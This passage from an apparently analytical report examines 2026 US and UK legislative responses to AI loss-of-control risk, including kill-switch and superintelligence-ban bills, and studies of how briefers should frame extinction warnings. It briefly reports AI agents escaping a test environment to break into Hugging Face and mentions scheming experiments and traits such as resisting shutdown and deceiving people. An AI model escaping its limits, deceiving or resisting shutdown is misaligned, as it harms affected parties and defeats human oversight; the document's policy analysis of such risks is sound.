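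Paul objected to the bill, not the briefing. He thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad rules, and worried that an open-ended requirement would apply to search engines and software that helps doctors check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could mean more delay.

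(HuffPost Greece has Hinton asking the Senate to pass the bill, and calls it his own. Only a senator can make such a request, and A News is clear that Kennedy did.)

Paul had a point if Kennedy's bill didn't clearly define which models counted as advanced. A committee could have quickly fixed that by limiting the rule to the few most powerful systems, but Kennedy was trying to avoid committees because they are slow. As a result, although both senators thought superintelligence deserved the Senate's attention, they ended the day without a law or a study.

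### From incident reports to a ban

Kennedy's bill was one of many. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists more than a dozen, and those that bear most directly on loss of control differ greatly in what they would require. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September that neither Kennedy's bill nor those from Sanders and Josh Hawley had a timetable for a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to some of the other bills after the elections.

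| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Require risk plans, incident reports and audits, and let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model | 11 co-sponsors in November; Trahan rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte | Crowell & Moring; Lau and colleagues |
| Testing bill (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | No vote scheduled in September | Roll Call; Stanciuc |
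| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue developers and operators | Still a proposal in November | Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Require a working off-switch and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown | In committee since July; Lieu planned to press for it in the new Congress | HuffPost Greece; Crowell & Moring |
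| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require an off-switch that the company operates | Paul blocked quick passage on 16 September | A News |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Forbid models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist | Planned in November | Crowell & Moring |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules | Introduced in September; still a proposal on 4 December | Crowell & Moring |

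None of these had become law by 4 December, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation. Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends, so in January the sponsors have to reintroduce them and look for co-sponsors again.

A member who agrees that AI is dangerous and fears loss of control could reasonably support any row of this table, and could also oppose most of them. Each version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, has lost some potential supporters. The September version would have stopped states from making their own laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and some safety advocates who might otherwise have supported it. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte hadn't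 signed on to the changes.

The Sanders and Casar bill goes furthest, and its definition of superintelligence is broad. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's summary. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already count. The bill also covers "precursor" traits such as the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Broad drafting makes sense because a law that applies only once superintelligence exists would come too late. But Paul's objection about sweeping in ordinary products is more justified here than it was against Kennedy's bill.

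Even Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns on the subject as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, didn't endorse the ban. He credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said he wanted something "more measured". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. Casar said that others, including people in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without such a deal. The bill would direct the new department to seek a deal, but the pause wouldn't depend on reaching one.

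The administration reached an agreement faster because it asked for less. In September the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary steps such as using internal and external auditors. The White House called the accord "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

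He was speaking at a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September, where Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, as makers of other faulty products do. The idea appeals to politicians because it uses law that everybody already understands. It would probably make companies more careful about incidents like the one in July. It does less to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or be compensated, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies no reason to guard against it. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

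Advocates can go to court without a committee's permission. The day before the Senate hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the group wanted an order keeping the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the case had no merit.

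### Committees and the new majority

Congress has no committee for AI, so the committees that handle national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection each cover part of it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee to cover all of AI, and Ted Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Solender reported in September that the idea was widely popular. But by November, according to Lau and colleagues, some of the Democrats about to take over existing House committees were lobbying against it because they didn't want to lose their part of the subject.

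One supporter of a select committee, an anonymous Democrat who is the party's senior member on a House committee, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same person favoured a select committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn a lot about AI if another panel could do it for them. A select committee could give a few members time to understand the warning properly, but it might also excuse the other members, who would still have votes, from trying.

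Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This gives the new majority a reason to act, but the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. The result therefore doesn't separate voters angry about their electricity bills from those afraid of extinction. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That is slightly better evidence of concern about the technology itself, though the poll doesn't show why they thought so.

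A majority also isn't enough to make a law the president opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Kennedy, Hawley and Moran might join them, but Hawley wants lawsuits and Kennedy wants a switch, so the Democrats can't assume that all three would back the same bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. AP's summary of what the framework asks Congress to do lists protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, but doesn't mention loss of control.

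Congress made progress on related matters. At the end of September, the only action it could plausibly take before the elections was a measure on the electricity costs of AI, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless". On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. Later that month, after a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China. In each case, leaders of both parties, or large numbers of their members, already agreed about the problem, and a committee knew it was responsible for dealing with it.

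House members from both parties have also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. It plans to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. A caucus can't send a bill to the floor, but it could settle some arguments about remedies before a committee has to.

### UK ministers and backbenchers

In the UK, most of the officials who were persuaded lacked the power to decide. ControlAI had 125 signatories by May 2026, almost all of whom signed before the incidents of that summer. Parliament had also begun to discuss the subject, and the House of Lords held two debates. Debates are useful because a minister has to answer in public, but the minister can give a polite answer without changing anything.

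An amendment in March 2026 on emergency shutdown powers was a more serious attempt, because an amendment proposes words for an actual law. It was also fairly modest, since a government can accept a power to shut down AI in an emergency without agreeing that superintelligence is coming or that anyone should ban it. But backbenchers can't add words to a law unless a majority votes for them, and the government normally has the majority in the Commons. The bill's official record shows whether the amendment survived, which can't be inferred from the length of ControlAI's list. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence also needs a majority, and it has even less chance of success because it lacks government backing.

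So ministers are the people to persuade, but they hear far more from the industry. By lgonza's count, they held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters in about a year, and about one with ControlAI.

That ratio is misleading, partly because ControlAI aims mainly for backbenchers. It also compares a whole industry with a single campaign. If a hundred organisations shared the 530 meetings, each would have had about five. A meeting about AI may also concern a new data centre or hospital software, with no mention of losing control of AI. And a count of ministers' meetings could easily miss ControlAI's briefing at the prime minister's office, which may have mattered more than dozens of those meetings.

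A better comparison would count only the meetings at which anyone discussed the binding regulation the government had promised, and record who attended. The ratio would surely be lower than 530 to one, but it would probably still favour the companies, because they can offer the investment ministers want.

Company heads in the US get this kind of access too. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). Two months later, Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify in public about rogue AI. A senator who first hears about an accident privately from the company that caused it may understand it largely as the company describes it, though Warner had good reason to want the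 facts from the people responsible.

### Whether the hack did what briefings couldn't

One real incident may have achieved more than three years of meetings did. ControlAI's small US team had met 18 members of Congress in about nine months, while dozens demanded action within three days of Coxon's post. Lieu's career fits this explanation especially well. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the following year said he would need to know what harm a law was meant to prevent. By September 2026 he was promoting the Kill Switch Act and saying the Hugging Face incident showed how quickly an imagined risk can become real, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*. He told CNN that if people can't turn off rogue systems, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse on an island.

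The breach was in July, but the rush of demands in Congress came about eight weeks later, after Coxon resigned. The August recess explains some of the gap, but Solender and The Straits Times both credit Coxon with setting off the alarm. His warning was much like those briefers had given for years, but it came with his resignation, and he could point to a recent break-in. Sanders mentioned both the resignation and the breach in his letter inviting senators to the briefing. This sequence doesn't show whether the breach or Coxon's resignation and warning would have been enough alone to prompt the demands.

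Some of the bills also predated the alarm over the breach. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the breach. Lieu and Moran's bill had been in committee since July, the month of the breach, so the breach may have helped it or merely come at a convenient time. The administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, soon after the breach, but fear of Anthropic's Mythos model had already led it to order some oversight in June.

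The briefing by Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra can't have caused Kennedy's bill, because the press was already reporting his plans the previous morning. Sanders and Casar had announced theirs the week before. The briefing may have strengthened Kennedy's resolve or improved his explanation of the danger, but he probably attended because he was already worried.

The incident most clearly affected the kind of action members had in mind. Hawley and Murphy's bill deals with hacking by AI agents. So does a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, which would have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents. Crowell & Moring link both bills to the recent breaches. These are sensible responses to a break-in. They might also help with loss of control, since an agent that can't leave its test environment can do little harm outside it. But an official who passes a law against the last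 incident may feel that no more action is needed, while the briefers' warning is about systems far more capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

The UK signatures suggest that incidents aren't the only thing that moves officials. Almost all of those parliamentarians signed before the summer, when the main evidence was experiments and the word of experts. But signing was easier than voting for a law, and so was posting on X, as some American legislators did after Coxon resigned.

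Existing records could help separate the two causes. Congress publishes the date each member co-sponsors a bill, and ControlAI knows which offices it met before July. If those offices signed on to the kill-switch or testing bills sooner after the breach than similar offices that had never been briefed, the meetings probably prepared them to act on the news. ControlAI would have to match the offices by at least party and committee, because members who agree to meet a campaigner about extinction were more likely to sign anyway.

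## Whether to begin with extinction or with nearer harms

Briefers who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone still disagree about whether to say so at the start of a meeting. Some think officials respect a plain warning and that a softened one produces weak laws. Others would begin with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, because extinction seems remote and moves few people to act. Most officials give a briefer one meeting and remember a point or two from it, so the opening may decide what they remember.

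### The argument for saying it plainly

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for candour in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks officials will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if briefers seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if briefers treat it as one.

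Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. "My worries are much bigger than that," the official replied, adding that superintelligence could wipe people out, starting in as little as three years. The guests' caution could have left an already worried official thinking that the experts weren't worried. But one dinner is weak evidence about officials in general, and Soares can't share the details of others. He also mentions the objection that politicians may just be telling their supporters what they want to hear.

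Soares's main example from policy is SB 1047, a California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts were mild, the legislature weakened them before passing the bill, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance were still talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He asks why people would propose annual reports if they really believed everyone was going to die.

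Soares admits that the episode fits both readings. His quotes from Cruz and Vance are also weak evidence, because neither had a vote in California and the remarks are about regulation in general. His point about the mismatch between the warning and the request is better. An official who hears that AI might kill everyone, and is then asked for a reporting rule, will wonder whether the briefer means it. The briefer can address this by calling the rule a first step and describing the later ones. That should also reassure officials who suspect that a modest request hides a drastic one.

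Soares's other evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. This is a good result for such a blunt book, but people who dislike a book usually decline to endorse it. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when he wrote the essay none would do so in public. So candour may work well in a private meeting and still leave officials afraid to repeat in public what they heard.

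García Martínez also tells officials about extinction, but she brings up the 2023 statement first because she thinks talk of AI escaping containment can seem abrupt without groundwork. Parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's own statement, so the word "extinction" doesn't frighten off every politician. No comparison group of officials heard a milder opening, so we don't know whether more would have signed after one.

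According to 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If that is right, a plain warning gives them a reason to act that a softened one doesn't, because an official who has heard only about deepfakes can later say truthfully that nobody mentioned losing control of AI.

### The argument for beginning nearer home

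Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, wants people to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives, not as this abstract tech thing". Her remark, in AI Now's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, is about building public pressure, which she has come to think government lobbying needs to succeed.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer a psychological explanation for why extinction warnings haven't produced a mass movement. They name three barriers:

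- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message or clinging to what they already believe.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic.
- People engage less with things they can't connect to their own experience, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The first barrier looks weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, because the fear-appeal experiments found no condition in which frightening messages reliably backfired. The second probably applies to officials too, since they cite evidence that educated people make this mistake even when aware of it. A briefer can partly avoid it by arguing from what AI systems have already done instead of asking the official to imagine a curve.

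Events can change the third barrier. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy even though its subject was the end of civilisation. They think it worked because people knew about Hiroshima, and many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster, but since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a briefer has been able to point to a real case of AI agents escaping their limits.

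*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, makes a more political argument. It cites the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner attributed partly to online content. Her father's campaign began with harmful posts on one platform and helped produce the Online Safety Act, a broad law that ministers can keep extending. A campaign about chatbots and children might likewise lead to testing, incident reports and independent oversight, which would also be useful against more advanced AI.

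The founder calls this overlap the least proven part of the argument. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot flirts with children may have no power to ask whether a model tries to avoid shutdown, and no staff who would know how to find out. Starting a briefing with jobs also makes it easier for an official to miss the warning about extinction. Senator Blumenthal turned a sentence about the end of humanity into a question about jobs unprompted. An official who hears about jobs first may leave with a retraining bill in mind and no idea that the briefer was worried about anything else.

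The founder is arguing about how to mobilise voters and praises ControlAI's work with parliamentarians, so the two sides disagree more about marches and petitions than about briefings.

### What moves the public

The best-designed test of the second argument is a trial published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a UK research group that studies social movements. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

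| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top harm scored 100, so the index probably scores the harms relative to one another, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the groups. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for.

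Trippenbach and colleagues ran a different test in the US in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 1,063 people saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, though it was fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

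This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it only produces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade someone to write to their representative. The test also recorded which messages people said would move them, not whether they then did anything.

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, and this is the most reliable finding in the dispute. The studies agree less about what should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test, which didn't include the environment among its six themes, and well behind the environment in the British one. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A briefer who talks about jobs instead of extinction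 could therefore gain interest without prompting action.

(The LessWrong post also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and cites the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on polls that include the foundation's own, describe it as steady at around 60%. Briefers should leave the first figure alone until somebody explains the difference.)

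The post finds the same pattern in how people behave. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is poor because signing a petition takes less effort than marching through London in winter. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also reports that PauseAI organised the march with another group, Pull the Plug, and that speakers and marchers were worried about labour, art and democracy as well as extinction. The small turnout therefore can't be blamed on the extinction message alone.

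Both message tests took place before the summer of the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Care2's online petition to three US senators, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, collected 29,455 signatures. These numbers are small for countries of this size, and the break-in may have frightened the people who signed up as much as Coxon did. But they suggest that the risk of extinction can move people once something has made it seem less remote.

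People can also come to believe in the danger without acting on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which gives a very blunt warning of extinction. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

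The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, so it was unlike the general public. It was more like the officials who accept a meeting about AI risk. They have also agreed to listen, most know little about the subject, and they can ask questions, whereas people in the message tests saw only a sentence or a short text. The Harvard result suggests that opening with extinction needn't put such listeners off. But nobody checked weeks later whether the change had lasted, and the result doesn't show that a talk about jobs and children would have achieved less.

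A pilot study by Noah Wilson supports the same conclusion, though with weaker evidence. Wilson reports that after people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures may be inflated, because people who have just read a warning can usually guess which answer the questioner hopes to hear.

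### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings attract so much attention that they draw it away from people AI is already hurting. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

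That reply is fair if people can worry about extinction without worrying less about nearer harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and UK. Warnings about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It breaks the objection into steps, including whether politicians have shifted their focus to future dangers and whether such a shift would reduce attention to present ones, and finds the objection largely unsupported. Attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown while people talked about extinction.

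Survey respondents can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that devotes its only free week to superintelligence can't also use it for facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and says that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Officials who raise the objection may be thinking of their own schedules. A briefer can honestly tell them that the warning won't make voters care less about deepfakes, but not that it will take none of the committee's time.

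If concern about extinction and concern about nearer harms don't compete, briefers can cover both in one meeting, and the dispute is mostly about which to raise first.

### What anyone knows about officials

All of these experiments tested the public, and officials have different reasons for listening. A voter who finds extinction remote can ignore it, but a defence minister's job is partly to think about remote disasters. However, an MP who signs a petition, unlike a voter, may have to defend the signature on the radio. A briefer can therefore use the public's ranking to predict what voters are likely to bring up with their MP, but not to determine which opening will make the MP understand the problem.

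In the closest experiment on officials, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff emailed US state legislators about AI policy, sending some a story and others expert information. The legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information. This suggests that a briefer needn't choose a dry report over an account of what happened at Hugging Face. But the experiment didn't compare extinction with nearer harms. Engaging with an email also doesn't mean understanding it, and in many offices an aide is the first person to open it.

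Researchers can test messages on the public cheaply. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or roughly $8 each. Researchers can't recruit a panel of MPs at that price. A campaign could instead test messages in its meetings with MPs, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to open with extinction or a present harm, then covering the same points and making the same request either way.

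Comparing the two openings would take many meetings. If 50% of officials sign after one opening and 35% after the other, a campaign would need about 170 meetings with each opening to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That total of 340 is more than twice as many as ControlAI had held in the UK by May 2026. If the weaker opening cut the share who sign from 50% to 25%, about 60 meetings with each would be enough. A single campaign could therefore find out whether one opening is much worse, but would need several years or some partners to detect a smaller difference.

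### Analogies with bridges, medicines and aircraft

Whatever they open with, briefers need to make the danger understandable. García Martínez's comparison with other dangerous industries is hard to dismiss, because an official who disagrees has to argue either that the standards for bridges are too strict or that AI is different, and either argument is worth discussing in a meeting. The comparison also gives the official an easily repeated principle, that the company must prove the product safe before anyone uses it.

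García Martínez reports that the conversation drifts into the example. An official who once sat on a transport committee may have a lot to say about bridges, which can use up much of a 45-minute meeting.

The comparison can also mislead. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear and then require it to carry several times as much, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether an AI system will stay under control. A medicine does nothing until somebody takes it, but an AI system can do harm before it is sold, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during a test. An official who takes the comparison too literally may think that a safety certificate before sale would be enough, and that an agency could start issuing them next year. ControlAI's polling suggests that the principle is popular, but nobody seems to have measured whether the analogy helps people understand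 why AI is hard to control.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* offers some evidence about which descriptions of AI frighten people, from an experiment on members of the public. In June 2023, researchers used ChatGPT to draft stories about AI risk, then edited them so that the stories differed only in the feature being tested. They concluded that vivid stories may work well, particularly those that put a human face to the danger. They recommend comparisons people can picture, such as AI systems earning money and renting more computers until there is a "population" of billions. They took no position on whether more concern is good, and noted that the television drama *Chernobyl* may have made people too worried about nuclear power. A briefer can also make a story too vivid, since an official may remember a gripping story as fiction.

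### Live demonstrations

A demonstration lets officials see what AI can do, which should help those who think it is only good for recipes. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought research groups from 14 universities to a House office building to show their work to congressional staff. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes visitors trying tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed.

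Staff who watched this probably came away believing that AI is powerful and dangerous. They may not have learned anything about losing control of it, because a person who uses a tool to design a virus or fake a voice still controls the tool. To show loss of control, a briefer has to demonstrate a system doing something its operator didn't want. García Martínez recommends a video of under two minutes in which the testing group Apollo Research explains its experiments on scheming. Officials who watch it should ask what instructions the system had received, and a briefer who can't answer will lose more credibility than they gained by showing it.

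The organisers said they were confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass a law, but they reported no measured effect in their press release. The only member of Congress they named in it was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who may have needed the demonstration less than most other House members.

### Courses lasting several days

Longer courses leave time to explain topics properly and let staff hear from people who aren't asking for a signature. Stanford's first congressional course devoted to AI taught 25 staff members from both parties over three days in August 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022). The course covered jobs, privacy, deepfakes, health care, competition with China and the large models that companies were racing to build. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs the institute, said that people who don't work with AI find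 it hard to separate "the hype or gloom" from what is really happening.

That is a sensible aim, but a course that promises to cut through gloom may teach staff to treat warnings about extinction as mere gloom. What staff learn can also go out of date while they still feel well informed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the 2022 class that his team had studied hundreds of jobs and hadn't found one in which machine learning could do every task. ChatGPT came out less than four months later. A staff member with careful notes from the class might have used them to reassure their boss for years, and would have been harder to brief than a colleague who hadn't taken the course.

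Stanford's account of the course describes what the speakers said but doesn't show what the staff understood. The institute could find out by asking each class on the first morning, on the last afternoon and six months later to explain the argument that humans could lose control of AI.
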